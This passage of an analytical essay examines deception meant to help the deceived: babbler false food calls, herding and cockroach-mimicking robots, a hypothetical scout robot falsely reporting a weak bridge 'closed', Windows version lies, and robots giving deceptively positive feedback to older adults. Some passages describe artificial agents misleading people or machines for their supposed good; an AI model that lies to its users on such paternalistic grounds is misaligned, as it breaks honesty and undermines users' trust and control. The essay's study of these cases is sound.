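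The false call can work because other purr calls are true. Radford and Ridley (2006), in *Recruitment Calling*, studied slightly older fledglings, which found at least 95% of their own food but were still poor foragers. They followed 12 groups of babblers and watched 48 adults for 193 hours. An adult foraging alone purred about once every 100 minutes, and other birds tended to join it. The 36 fledglings never gave the call in 51 hours of observation.

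To check that the call itself attracted the birds, Radford and Ridley played recordings to ten groups. A bird approached the loudspeaker in eight of ten trials with a purr call, but in two of ten with an ordinary contact call (p = 0.023). Natural calls drew a similar response, with 82 of 108 bringing another bird within 20 seconds. The caller purred again after 20 of the 26 that failed, and 16 of these second calls succeeded. Fledglings were more likely than adults to respond, and took about 10 seconds on average, compared with 17 for adults.

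These calls were honest. Adults purred only at places where food was plentiful and easy to share, such as termite nests. Of ten dominant males given half a boiled egg yolk, eight purred when it was crumbled and two when it was in one piece. The 27 fledglings that answered a call caught more food per minute and stayed longer than they had at their previous patches. The 13 that ignored a call showed no significant improvement at the next patch they chose for themselves.

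A fledgling that always comes when an adult purrs will often eat well. It may sometimes find no food, but an unnecessary walk does it little harm. The drongo's false alarms, by contrast, keep working because ignoring a genuine alarm could be fatal.

### Birch's conditions, one by one

Condition (a) requires the signal to produce some behaviour in the receiver. The purr call clearly does, since fledglings approach.

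Condition (b) is the hardest to assess. It requires the signal to raise the probability of a state other than the actual one, and the receiver to respond because of what it gains in that other state. Here, that state is the adult having food. Suppose a nearby adult has food for a fledgling one time in ten, and half of all purr calls come with food. A purr then raises the probability of food from 0.1 to 0.5, even when the adult has none.

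But a fledgling that hears a purr after an alarm has heard two signals. If adults never fed their young in the minutes after an alarm, the probability of food would then be zero with or without the purr. Birch's formula includes only the purr. That suits a bird that has not yet learned what alarms mean, but it is hard to reconcile with the account of probability he takes from Skyrms, in which probabilities depend on the signals the receiver has received.

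Adult babblers do seem to feed some of their young more after an alarm. In a study described in Discover's *Baby Birds Blackmail Parents for More Food*, adults that heard recorded alarm calls of other species nearly doubled the food they gave to young on the ground, but fed young in the nest no differently. The researchers tentatively suggested that well-fed fledglings take fewer risks, so the extra food might help get them back to the safety of the bushes.

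This finding partly supports Birch's case, because if food often follows an alarm, a purr can still make food more probable. But it also weakens his case, because some of the purr calls after alarms may then come with food and so be honest. Only calls without food can be deceptive, and it would be useful to know how many there are.

The second half of condition (b) concerns the history of the response. Birch argues that a fledgling approaches because it has learned to associate the call with food, not because approaching has ever helped it escape a predator. The timing supports him, since a bird on its first day out of the nest has heard the purr call at many meals but has had very little chance to learn that following adults can get it out of danger.

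Natural selection raises a more serious difficulty than learning does. If adults' calls have persisted because they save fledglings from predators, then fledglings that ignored the calls must have died more often, and any inherited tendency to learn the call quickly or follow it readily would have spread. The benefit of escaping would then partly explain why fledglings respond to the call, which condition (b) rules out. Birch could reply that young birds would learn to approach a food call anyway, so the escapes have made no difference to how they respond. The playbacks at the nest only partly support this reply, because they show how a nestling acquires the response but not why babblers acquire it so easily.

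Condition (c) requires the sender to give the call as part of a strategy. Observers have repeatedly seen adults train nestlings to associate the call with food and later use it without food. For Birch's purposes, adults can either inherit this strategy genetically or learn it.

Condition (d) requires selection to have maintained the strategy at least partly because of the response it produces after an alarm. Birch calls this a reasonable hypothesis. Adults don't seem to benefit immediately from purring at the nest. They start purring before nestlings respond, and they purr while delivering food rather than before, so the call is unlikely to make feeding more efficient. The benefit presumably comes after the young have left the nest, but it may come mainly from leading them to food. If that alone were enough to maintain the calls, their use after alarms could be a useful by-product, and condition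 (d) would not be met.

The babbler meets conditions (a) and (c) and probably (b) and (d). There is good evidence that the fledglings expect food. There is weaker evidence that selection through escapes from predators has shaped the adults' behaviour but not the fledglings'.

### "Food" or "come here"?

The purr call might simply mean "come here". Adults use it to deliver food, share a feeding site, move the group and get young away from danger, and in each case they need the fledgling to approach. If so, an adult that purrs after an alarm is not deceiving the fledgling, because the call is as true then as at any other time.

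The playbacks of calls given with and without food can't show whether the young birds expected food. The birds responded the same way to both, which Raihani and Ridley take as a sign that they expected food each time, but a call that meant "come here" would also get the same response both times.

Begging is better evidence, because it makes sense as a response to food but not to an invitation to move. The effect of hunger is also better evidence. Both findings come from nestlings, though, which cannot follow an adult. Once fledglings can move about, they might learn something more general, for example that going to an adult that purrs usually benefits them.

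Researchers could test this by feeding some fledglings shortly before an alarm. If the call means food to them, the fed birds should be slower than hungry ones to approach a purring adult. If it means "come here", feeding should make little difference. The result would matter most for Artiga and Paternotte's later definition, which requires the signal to produce a false representation. Under Birch's definition, the call need not mean anything in particular, as long as the fledgling responds because of past meals.

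Birch accepts a mild version of this reading for the calls that lead young birds between feeding sites. He suggests that these calls might still mean "food here", in a broader sense than at the nest, because the birds will find food when they arrive. The calls after alarms are harder to explain this way, since the adult is leading the young away from a threat, not towards food.

### Cooperative, but perhaps not altruistic

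The fledglings probably gain from the deception. If the adult kept quiet, they would stay near the predator, and an honest alarm call would help little more because they do not yet respond to alarms as adults do. The size of the gain is hard to measure because biologists rarely see predators attack babblers.

This makes the deception cooperative in Birch's sense, provided selection has maintained the calls because they benefit the fledglings. It is also altruistic if calling reduces the adult's own reproductive success, a question that arises for helpers but not for parents.

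Calling does seem to harm the caller. Adults that purr at high rates put on less weight, and a call could attract a predator. Birch points out that a call that attracted the predator would usually fail to help the fledgling too, so this can happen only rarely if the strategy works. He thinks that even rare attacks would probably make calling harmful to the caller overall, because the caller gets no apparent benefit from it.

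Radford and Ridley, however, suggest how adults may benefit from calling fledglings to food. Sharing a patch has a disadvantage for the caller, because callers that other birds joined stayed for 99 seconds on average, compared with 140 seconds for callers that no bird joined. But if more of the young survive, the group grows, and a larger group may be safer from predators and do better in contests with its neighbours. Both helpers and breeders could benefit. The same would apply when fledglings survive because of a purr call after an alarm.

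A helper might therefore make up for a small risk today over several years of life in a larger group, which would make the deception mutualistic. The deception would be altruistic if the helper never made up for the risk, but showing this would require comparing the lifetime reproduction of helpers that call often with that of helpers that call rarely. Birch concludes only that altruism is a serious possibility.

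### Why such cases are rare

Birch suspects that biologists have missed some cases of cooperative deception because of their definitions, but he also thinks it really is rare, because it requires an unusual difference between sender and receiver.

To deceive a receiver for its own good, the sender must know something about the world that the receiver doesn't and be better equipped to determine what the receiver should do about it. For instance, past encounters with predators must have shaped how the adult calls but not how the fledgling responds. The two must also share enough interests for the sender's strategy to persist when it helps the receiver.

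Adults and young can easily differ in this way in a species that learns, because each generation starts without the experience of the last. Birch finds it hard to imagine how the conditions could arise in other relationships, so he suggests looking for further examples where a young animal doesn't yet respond well to the signals adults use among themselves, but has already learned to respond to some other signal in a way that happens to help.

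Even then, the opportunity for deception is brief, because once young babblers respond to alarms as adults do, an honest alarm call works as well as a food call. In the meantime, a food call is useful because adults can teach it safely by pairing the sound with a meal many times a day. A nestling that had to learn about predators by trial and error might not survive its first mistake.

Parents can also protect their young by deceiving a predator, whose interests they don't need to share. Thornbills, small Australian birds, give false hawk alarms when a larger bird called a currawong attacks their nest. Currawongs then scan the sky or flee, and the delay gives the nestlings a chance to escape. Like the babbler, the thornbill uses a false signal to save young birds, but the animal it deceives loses a meal.

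A robot's designers may know about dangers that an animal has never encountered, such as jet engines, and can build a robot to protect the animal from them.

### The robot sheepdog

Shim and Arkin's only example of class N-O-B is a robot sheepdog. Richard Vaughan and colleagues developed such a robot in Britain in the late 1990s, but tested it on ducks, which flock much like sheep and are small and slow enough for indoor experiments.

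A camera hung over a circular arena about seven metres wide. A computer used its images to locate the robot and the centre of the flock of ducks, then sent the robot instructions by radio.

The control rule had two parts. The robot was drawn towards the flock, more strongly the further the flock was from its destination, and it was also pushed away from the destination with a constant strength. Suppose the robot is directly behind the flock, with the destination straight ahead. Its speed towards the ducks is then

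*v* = *ad* − *b*,

where *d* is the distance from the flock to the destination and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 0.5 per second and *b* is 0.5 metres per second, the robot advances at 1.5 metres per second when the flock has four metres to go, and at 0.5 when it has two. It stops when the flock is one metre away. The robot thus puts less pressure on the ducks as they approach the destination. When it isn't directly behind them, the push away from the destination tends to move it round to the far side of the flock.

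Vaughan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated ducks that were attracted to one another and repelled by the robot. It worked in simulation and then with live ducks, which the robot gathered and moved to the chosen place. It was not always reliable, because simple rules of this kind often split the flock. Human shepherds regroup a split flock before driving it on.

The method relies on how flocking animals respond to a predator. Each one tries to get closer to its neighbours or into the middle of the group, where it is less likely to be attacked. A frightened flock therefore moves together, which makes it possible to steer.

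### Misled, or merely frightened?

The robot was not going to eat the ducks, so one could say that it misled them by acting like a predator. The case seems to meet Birch's conditions. The robot's approach made the ducks retreat, and if ducks retreat from approaching animals because this saved their ancestors from predators, they responded to the robot because retreating is beneficial in a different situation. The designers wrote the rule to produce that response, and their purpose takes the place of selection.

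But this reasoning is too broad. It would also mean that a real sheepdog deceives the sheep, since it doesn't usually eat them either, and that a farmer deceives a flock of geese by waving his arms at them. Birch's definition also applies only to signals, and it is doubtful whether simply moving towards an animal is one.

It also isn't clear what, if anything, the ducks got wrong. They might have retreated because they keep away from anything large that moves towards them quickly. That would be a correct response to a real hazard, since a robot could run over a duck. The ducks would have been mistaken only if they took the robot's approach as a sign of a predator in particular.

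To find out, researchers could let ducks spend time with a robot that approached but always stopped short of them. Ducks that had expected an attack should gradually stop retreating. If the ducks instead kept just enough distance to avoid a collision, they would have been responding to the robot's actual speed and size. A second test could add a predator's features, such as a fox's shape or smell, without changing how the robot moved. A stronger response would show that the ducks were responding to what the robot seemed to be.

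Arkin's laboratory later distinguished herding from deception. In their work on robots that lead others astray, Pettinati, Arkin and colleagues discuss the herding of ducks and of birds near airports. They say these methods rely on fear, with the robot "acting as a predator-like agent", and are "fundamentally different" from their own deceptive approach. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Arkin and Shim had earlier classified the robot sheepdog as deceptive.

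Pettinati and colleagues' reason is that their deceivers look exactly like the robots they mislead. That distinguishes the two methods, but it can't be what makes one of them deceptive, because many deceivers look nothing like their targets. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot, for example, misled its opponent with fallen markers. A better reason is that fear doesn't require a false signal. A robot can drive an animal away by being a real nuisance or a real danger.

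### What the flock gains

The ducks gained nothing from being moved across the arena, and the experiment may have stressed them. The experimenters chose the destination to test the robot. Even on a farm, the person who wants the flock moved is usually the one who benefits.

Herding can help the animals, for example by moving sheep out of a field that is about to flood. The same robot, following the same rule, could also drive them onto a lorry bound for the slaughterhouse. The classification by outcome therefore depends on the destination, as it did for the robots that followed a leader and its shills.

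Slaughterhouses lead sheep in by attraction instead of fear. A resident "Judas" sheep walks in ahead of new arrivals, which follow because sheep tend to follow one another. This is a better candidate for deception than herding, since the new arrivals treat the other sheep's movement as a sign that the way is safe. But it harms the new arrivals, because they are led to their deaths.

If we classify by aim, the robot sheepdog doesn't belong in N-O-B either, unless somebody uses it to protect the flock. Shim and Arkin include it because deception lets the robot control the sheep, but control benefits whoever has it. Counting the owner as part of "self" would move the example to N-S-B, if it is deception at all.

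### Robots among cockroaches

Some robots mislead animals by passing as members of their species. José Halloy and colleagues described the best-known example in 2007, in *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*. Their robots were small wheeled boxes that looked nothing like insects but smelled like cockroaches, because the researchers had covered them in paper treated with chemicals from the insects' outer skin.

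American cockroaches gather in dark places during the day. Each insect wanders about until it comes to a shelter, then stays longer if the shelter is dark and if other cockroaches are already there. A simple model of this behaviour gives the rate at which a cockroach leaves a shelter as

*θ* / (1 + *ρ*(*n*/*S*)²),

where *n* is the number of companions under the shelter, *S* is the number it can hold, *ρ* is the strength of their influence and *θ* is the rate at which a lone cockroach would leave. If four companions halve the rate, eight reduce it to a fifth and twelve to a tenth. A small early difference between two shelters can therefore grow until nearly the whole group is under one of them.

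The robots followed a similar rule and could detect both shelters and cockroaches. In the main experiment, one shelter was darker than the other, and the researchers programmed the robots to prefer the lighter one. They compared groups of 16 cockroaches with mixed groups of 12 cockroaches and four robots.

| Shelter the group chose | Cockroaches only | Cockroaches with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Darker | 73% of trials | 39% of trials |
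| Lighter | 27% of trials | 61% of trials |

Four robots programmed to prefer the lighter shelter were enough to reverse the insects' usual preference for the darker one in most trials. The robots also responded to the insects, so they did not control the group completely. In 39% of trials the group settled under the darker shelter.

The case for deception is much stronger here than with the ducks. A cockroach stays near something that smells of cockroach because staying near real cockroaches benefited its ancestors. The scent raises the probability that a real one is present, and the researchers applied it to make the insects stay near the robot. The scent also counts as deceptive mimicry on Artiga and Paternotte's later definition if it makes the insect represent a cockroach where there is only a robot.

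But the cockroaches' gain is much less clear. They would have found company without the robots, and the robots made them more likely to choose the lighter shelter, which cockroaches usually avoid, so they were worse off by their own preference. Nothing attacked them in that shelter, so the experiment doesn't show any harm, but it doesn't show a benefit either. The researchers gained the most, because they learned how a group reaches a decision and how a few members can change it.

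The same robots could benefit the cockroaches if the darker shelter contained a trap. They would still mislead the insects about what they were. Their bodies and program would not need to change, since they are already programmed to favor the lighter shelter. If a pest controller put the trap there instead, they could lead the insects into it.

### Steering birds away from aircraft

Birds near airports benefit more from being herded by robots than ducks in an arena do, because a collision with an aircraft usually kills them. In 2018, Aditya Paranjape, Soon-Jo Chung and colleagues published a method for steering a whole flock away from a protected area with a single drone, and tested it on wild birds in South Korea. Like the robot sheepdog, the drone uses the birds' tendency to stay together. It has to fly close enough to make them turn, but not so close that they scatter.

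The benefit to the birds is real but easy to exaggerate. Most flocks that cross an airfield never hit an aircraft, so a detour only occasionally saves a life. Every detour uses energy, and the birds may lose a good place to feed. A flock that passes once is probably better off being turned away from a busy runway, but a flock that a drone drives from the same field every morning might not be, especially if few aircraft use the runway.

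As with the ducks, it is unclear whether the drone deceives the birds. A drone does not look like any natural predator, but its rotors could injure a bird that came too close, so the birds may simply be avoiding a real danger.

A robot that resembles a predator is easier to classify. Biologists at the University of Groningen tested RobotFalcon, a remote-controlled aircraft with the shape and colours of a peregrine falcon. In trials over Dutch farmland, reported in 2022, it cleared flocks of birds from fields faster than an ordinary drone did. This suggests that the birds took it for a falcon, although the two machines also flew differently.

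If such a robot kept birds off a runway, it would probably mislead them and reduce their risk of being killed. It would mislead them largely through its appearance, so it would come close to filling the empty class N-O-P. But its main purpose would be to protect aircraft and passengers. Birch would call the deception cooperative only if people kept using the robot at least partly because it helped the birds. A conservation group that used one to keep ducks off a polluted pond would meet that condition, because the deception would be meant to help the ducks and would also help them.

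The table scores the cases on both questions.

| Case | Does it mislead the animal? | Does the animal benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult babbler purrs without food after an alarm | Probably, because the fledgling seems to expect food | Probably, by moving away from a predator |
| Adult babbler purrs at a good feeding site | No | Yes, it catches more food |
| Robot sheepdog drives ducks | Doubtful, since they may just be avoiding a moving object | Not in the experiment |
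| Scented robots join cockroaches | Yes, about whether the robots are cockroaches | No, they more often choose a shelter they would normally avoid |
| Drone steers birds away from an airport | Doubtful, for the same reason as with the ducks | Probably, if the risk of a collision outweighs the cost of the detour |
| Falcon-shaped robot clears birds from farmland | Probably, about whether it is a falcon | No, they lose a place to feed |

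## Machines deceived for their own good

A false signal that keeps a duck off a polluted pond may save the duck's life, but it is less obvious how deception could benefit a machine. The benefit could mean a higher score on the machine's task, the machine's preservation or its owner's interest, and these can conflict.

Suppose a survey drone photographs a forest fire and scores a point for each clear picture. Its owner wants to know whether the fire has crossed a certain road. A weather drone falsely reports that smoke hides the road, so the survey drone spends its flight over smoke-free woodland. It takes more clear pictures than it would have near the road and comes back undamaged, but the owner learns nothing about the road. If the weather drone had falsely reported that the air near the road was safe, the owner might have received a picture of the road but lost the drone.

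Task score is the best of these measures for classifying deception. Preservation counts as a benefit to a machine only if somebody has given it a value, and it is then part of the score. The owner's interest tends to make the classes hard to tell apart, because robots that work together often have the same owner, and anything that helps the deceived robot's owner then helps the deceiver's too. But a score can be badly designed, as the survey drone's was, so the most convincing cases are those in which the owner also gains.

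### A weak bridge

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a bridge or by a longer road. A delivery is worth 10 points, minus 2 for the time the bridge takes or 5 for the road. The bridge is open but weak. With its present load, the robot has a 20% chance of falling through, for a payoff of −100. If it takes the bridge, its expected payoff is therefore

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−100) = −13.6,

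compared with 5 for the road. The robot's planner doesn't take this into account, because it checks only whether a route is open and how long it is. A scout robot knows about the weakness and can report it, stay silent, or falsely report that the bridge is closed.

| Scout's report | Planner that ignores load warnings | Planner that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bridge, −13.6 | Bridge, −13.6 |
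| True: "open, but too weak for your load" | Bridge, −13.6 | Road, 5 |
| False: "closed" | Road, 5 | Road, 5 |

The robot with the faulty planner does 18.6 points better with the false report than with either the truth or silence. The gain disappears only if we compare its result with what a perfect planner would have achieved with the truth. The scout gains nothing on any baseline, so it would send the false report only if its designers had programmed it to help other robots.

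The scout needs to know about the planner's fault to tell whether the lie is necessary, but not to make it safe, since a loaded robot gets 5 with either planner. It also has to know how likely the bridge is to fail. If that probability is *p*, crossing is worth 8 − 108*p*, which is less than 5 only when *p* is above about 2.8%. An empty robot with a 1% chance of falling could expect 6.92 from crossing, so the false report would leave it 1.92 worse off.

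The scout must also predict what the planner will choose once it has ruled out the bridge. Suppose an older bridge nearby has an even chance of breaking under the robot, and a successful crossing there is worth 7. Crossing it would give the robot an expected payoff of −46.5. The lie is worth telling only if the chance of the planner picking the older bridge is below about 36%.

A false report can also outlast the situation it was meant for. If it stays in a shared map and leads ten empty robots to take the road, they lose a total of 19.2 points, more than the loaded robot gained.

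### When the truth would do as well

The deception works because the planner can use the word "closed" but not a load warning. If the planner also accepted instructions, the scout could send "take the road", which isn't false. The operator could also close the bridge to loaded robots, which would make the scout's report to them true.

A rule that compares the robot's weight with the bridge's limit might be enough to repair the planner. If half of all trips are loaded, a robot with the repaired planner and true reports averages 5.96 points a trip. A robot that is always told the bridge is closed averages 5, and a robot with the faulty planner and no false reports averages −3.34. A scout that lied only to loaded robots would do as well as the repair, but it would have to know what each robot was carrying.

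Deception is therefore mainly useful when nobody can change the planner or the messages in time. This can happen when the robot belongs to another company, its manufacturer has gone out of business, or it is a minute from the bridge.

### An early prediction

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted in *Artificial liars* (2000) that artificial agents would deceive both people and one another, with motives including war, commerce and fraud, but also "goodwill" and "our interest". That wording allows for a machine that deceives another machine for the deceived machine's own good, though "our interest" means the interest of people.

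An undated abstract with a similar title, *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, includes examples in which the deceiver's side gains. A database may give a false answer to an unauthorised user, human or software, to protect confidential information, and a bidding agent may hide how much its owner would pay. Castelfranchi's example of deception for the addressee's good is a personal assistant that misleads its human user to protect them from short-sighted choices.

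There seems to be no published example of a robot built to mislead another robot for the second robot's benefit. Multi-agent learning may be a promising place to look, since Milkowski and Weninger cite research in which training promoted deceptive signals even in cooperative games. If all the players share a score, a misleading signal that raises it also benefits the player it misleads. In the party game Mafia, for instance, an innocent player can pretend to be the detective so that the real one survives longer. This misleads the other innocent players but makes them more likely to win.

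### False version numbers

Ordinary software provides a closer match to the bridge. Some programs won't start unless they detect a particular version of Windows, even though they would work fine on the one installed. Microsoft's *Using the Win98VersionLie Fix* describes a remedy that intercepts the program's version request and returns "Windows 98", whatever the real version is, so the program runs.

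A small mistake in a version check can cause the problem. In an example from Microsoft, a program checks for Windows XP (version 5.1) or later by requiring the first number to be at least 5 and the second to be at least 1. Version 6.0 is later than 5.1 but fails the check because its second number is 0.

Microsoft made Windows 8.1 give programs a false version number by default. A program that requests the version gets 6.2, the number for Windows 8.0, unless its files declare it compatible with 8.1, in which case it gets the true number, 6.3. The deception stops when the program can handle the true number, much as young babblers no longer need a false food call once they respond properly to alarms.

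Microsoft calls this lying, but doesn't say the lie is for the program's good. Classifying it that way requires treating the program's task as its own, so that the program benefits from running. The case also seems to meet Birch's conditions if designers' purposes take the place of selection. The program runs when it receives "8.0" because its programmer knew that it worked on 8.0, and Microsoft supplies that answer because it makes the program run on 8.1.

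The program's owner usually also benefits. Microsoft estimates that finding and fixing faulty or unnecessary version checks costs an organisation well over a million dollars each time it moves to a new version. Microsoft presumably benefits too, because customers are more willing to upgrade if their old programs still work. If we count the companies behind the software, the deception is mutualistic.

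However, the false answer could harm some owners. Microsoft accepts that there can be valid reasons for checking the version, many of them regulatory. If a regulator had approved a medical program only for Windows 8.0, the false answer could let it run on 8.1 without anyone noticing, which would be against the owner's interest even though the program completed its task.

Microsoft also considered never changing the version number. It decided against this because some programmers want the exact version badly enough that they would find another way to get it, and that way might be harder to falsify. Deception that helps most of its targets can still provoke countermeasures if a few of them need the truth.

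Microsoft recommends fixing the version check where possible. In its documentation, it tells programmers to accept any version equal to or later than the one they need, unless they have legal or business reasons not to. In a blog post, it also advises anyone whose program works with a version lie to fix the program.

### Early receipts

Another near case comes from computer networks. Under the internet's Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a computer sends a limited amount of data and then waits for the destination to acknowledge it. This is slow over a satellite link because each acknowledgement takes a long time to return. *Performance Enhancing Proxies Intended to Mitigate Link-Related Degradations* (Border, Kojo and colleagues, 2001) describes proxies that sit between the two computers and can acknowledge the data as if they were the destination.

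Suppose a computer can have at most 60 kilobytes awaiting acknowledgement, and the round trip over a satellite link takes 0.6 seconds. It can then send at most 100 kilobytes a second. If a nearby proxy acknowledges the data after 0.02 seconds, the limit rises to 3,000 kilobytes a second, although the satellite link may not be able to carry that much.

The acknowledgement is false when the proxy sends it, because the data is still on its way. The sending computer gains speed, but if the link then fails, it may already have discarded its copy of data that never arrived. One could object that the acknowledgement is true and the proxy deceives nobody, because on such networks an acknowledgement has come to mean only that some machine has taken charge of the data.

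The user may know about the proxy even when the user's software has no information about it. Border and colleagues think the user, or in some cases the network's administrator, should know about the proxy and control whether to use it. A machine's owner can thus consent to the machine being misled. They also recommend proxies only where the two computers can't achieve an equivalent improvement in performance themselves. As with the bridge and the version check, they would prefer to remove the need for the false signal, in this case through new links that don't need proxies.

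### Prosocial lies in a model of people

Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, compared lies that benefit the listener, which they call prosocial, with antisocial lies. Their simulated agents are software but represent people, and the researchers say the model may be relevant only to humans.

Each agent has a true opinion *x* on some topic, between −1 and 1, and a public opinion *y*, which is the average of what it tells its neighbours in the network. It is honest with any neighbour with whom it shares another neighbour. To the rest, it reports

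*τx* ± (1 − *τ*)*y*′,

where *y*′ is the listener's public opinion and *τ* is the level of honesty, from 0 to 1. The plus sign gives a prosocial lie, which moves the report towards the listener's opinion. The minus sign gives an antisocial lie, which moves it towards the opposite opinion.

Suppose *τ* is 0.5, the speaker's true opinion is 0.8 and the listener's public opinion is −0.6. The prosocial lie is then 0.1 and the antisocial lie is 0.7. The antisocial lie is much closer to the speaker's true opinion, so the model distinguishes the two by whether they imply agreement, not by how much they mislead.

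The link between two agents grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

|(*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 3(*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2| − 1.

When all the opinions are at one extreme or the other, this gives four results:

| True opinions | Public opinions | Change in the link |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 3 |
| Opposite | Same | 2 |
| Same | Opposite | 0 |
| Opposite | Opposite | −1 |

A link breaks when it falls to zero. From time to time the program replaces broken links with new ones, starting with the agents that have the fewest links, so the total number of links stays the same.

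Iñiguez and colleagues measured how interconnected the agents were partly by the *clustering coefficient*, the probability that two neighbours of the same agent are also linked to each other. When lies were prosocial and agents were half-honest, the final network split into two large communities with weak links between them. When agents were completely dishonest, it split further into small, tight groups that dishonest agents still connected. Antisocial lies left the network much less connected, and almost every agent ended up isolated when there was no honesty at all.

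The clustering coefficient hardly changed with prosocial lies but rose steeply with antisocial ones, even though antisocial lies broke the network up. The coefficient measures how tightly an agent's neighbours are linked to one another, so it can be high in a network of small groups with no links between them, which makes it a poor measure of the whole network's cohesion.

The simulation's main result is partly built into its rules, because apparent agreement strengthens a link even between agents that privately disagree, and prosocial lies create apparent agreement. The simulation does add findings about the network as a whole. For example, moderately deceptive agents became the main bridges between groups, while completely dishonest ones ended up on the margins.

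In a later version of the model, agents decide each time whether to lie. In *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks*, Barrio, Govezensky and colleagues (2015) found that many agents told prosocial lies all the time, while antisocial lies were few and didn't last. But each agent weighs only its own gains and losses, such as saving face or the risk of being found out. Its lies may help the listener, but they are self-oriented when classified by aim.

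"Prosocial" lies of this kind might preserve a friendship between people, but they would not help the delivery robot. Its planner already treats the bridge as safe, so a scout that lied in this way would agree, and the robot would go onto the bridge.

### What carries over from people

Shim and Arkin came closest to building a robot that deceives others for their good. They analysed deception by motive, method and opportunity, a framework borrowed from criminology. The motive is a situation in which deception would help the one deceived. The method is the set of deceptive actions available, and the opportunity is the right moment and action.

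One program changes the true gesture of a small humanoid robot in one of two ways, following the distinction between hiding and showing. In deception by *omission*, the robot stays idle or neutral instead of making the gesture. In deception by *commission*, it makes an opposite gesture, such as "no" for "yes", or changes a detail, such as pointing at an orange instead of an apple. The program alters facial expression and distance from the person in a similar way, then discards contradictory combinations, such as a sad gesture with a happy face.

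The procedure is the same whoever benefits. Only the motive makes the deception other-oriented, and Shim and Arkin had not yet built the motive component when they published the gesture program.

In a 2016 paper, Shim and Arkin tested whether false feedback helps people. Thirty-four adults aged 58 to 95 sorted pills into weekly boxes while listening to lists of letters. Ten times during the task, a recording asked for the third letter from the end. A robot, or in another round a screen, then indicated whether the answer was right. Half of the participants always received true feedback. The others received positive feedback even for wrong answers once they had made more than two mistakes.

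With the robot, the deceived group answered an average of 5.33 of the ten questions correctly, and the honest group averaged 6.6. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.5), which is hard to reconcile with the small spreads they also report. Those spreads suggest that people may really have done worse when the robot deceived them. Either way, the trial didn't show that deception improved performance.

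The deceived group reported less frustration (p = 0.044), less time pressure (p = 0.009) and less effort (p = 0.006). These were three of six ratings, and only the result for effort would remain significant after a simple correction for testing all six. Shim and Arkin interpret the ratings as a sign of greater engagement, but people who reported less effort may have tried less hard.

Research on other-oriented deception still focuses on people. For example, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (Rogers, 2024) studies how people respond to robots that lie to benefit others.

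The framework of motive, method and opportunity could apply to machines with little change. The scout's motive is the fault in the planner and the risk of a fall. Its method could be to delete the bridge from the shared map or mark it as closed, and its opportunity lasts until the delivery robot reaches the bridge. The gestures, such as a sad face, would be useless because a route planner doesn't respond to them.

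The trial's main benefit doesn't carry over either, because a machine without feelings has no frustration to relieve. False praise could even do more damage to a machine than to a person, because a program that learns from feedback would become more likely to repeat any wrong answer marked as correct. False feedback could help a program with certain faults, such as a rule to give up after three failures when a fourth attempt would probably succeed, but the program's maintainer could simply raise the limit to four.
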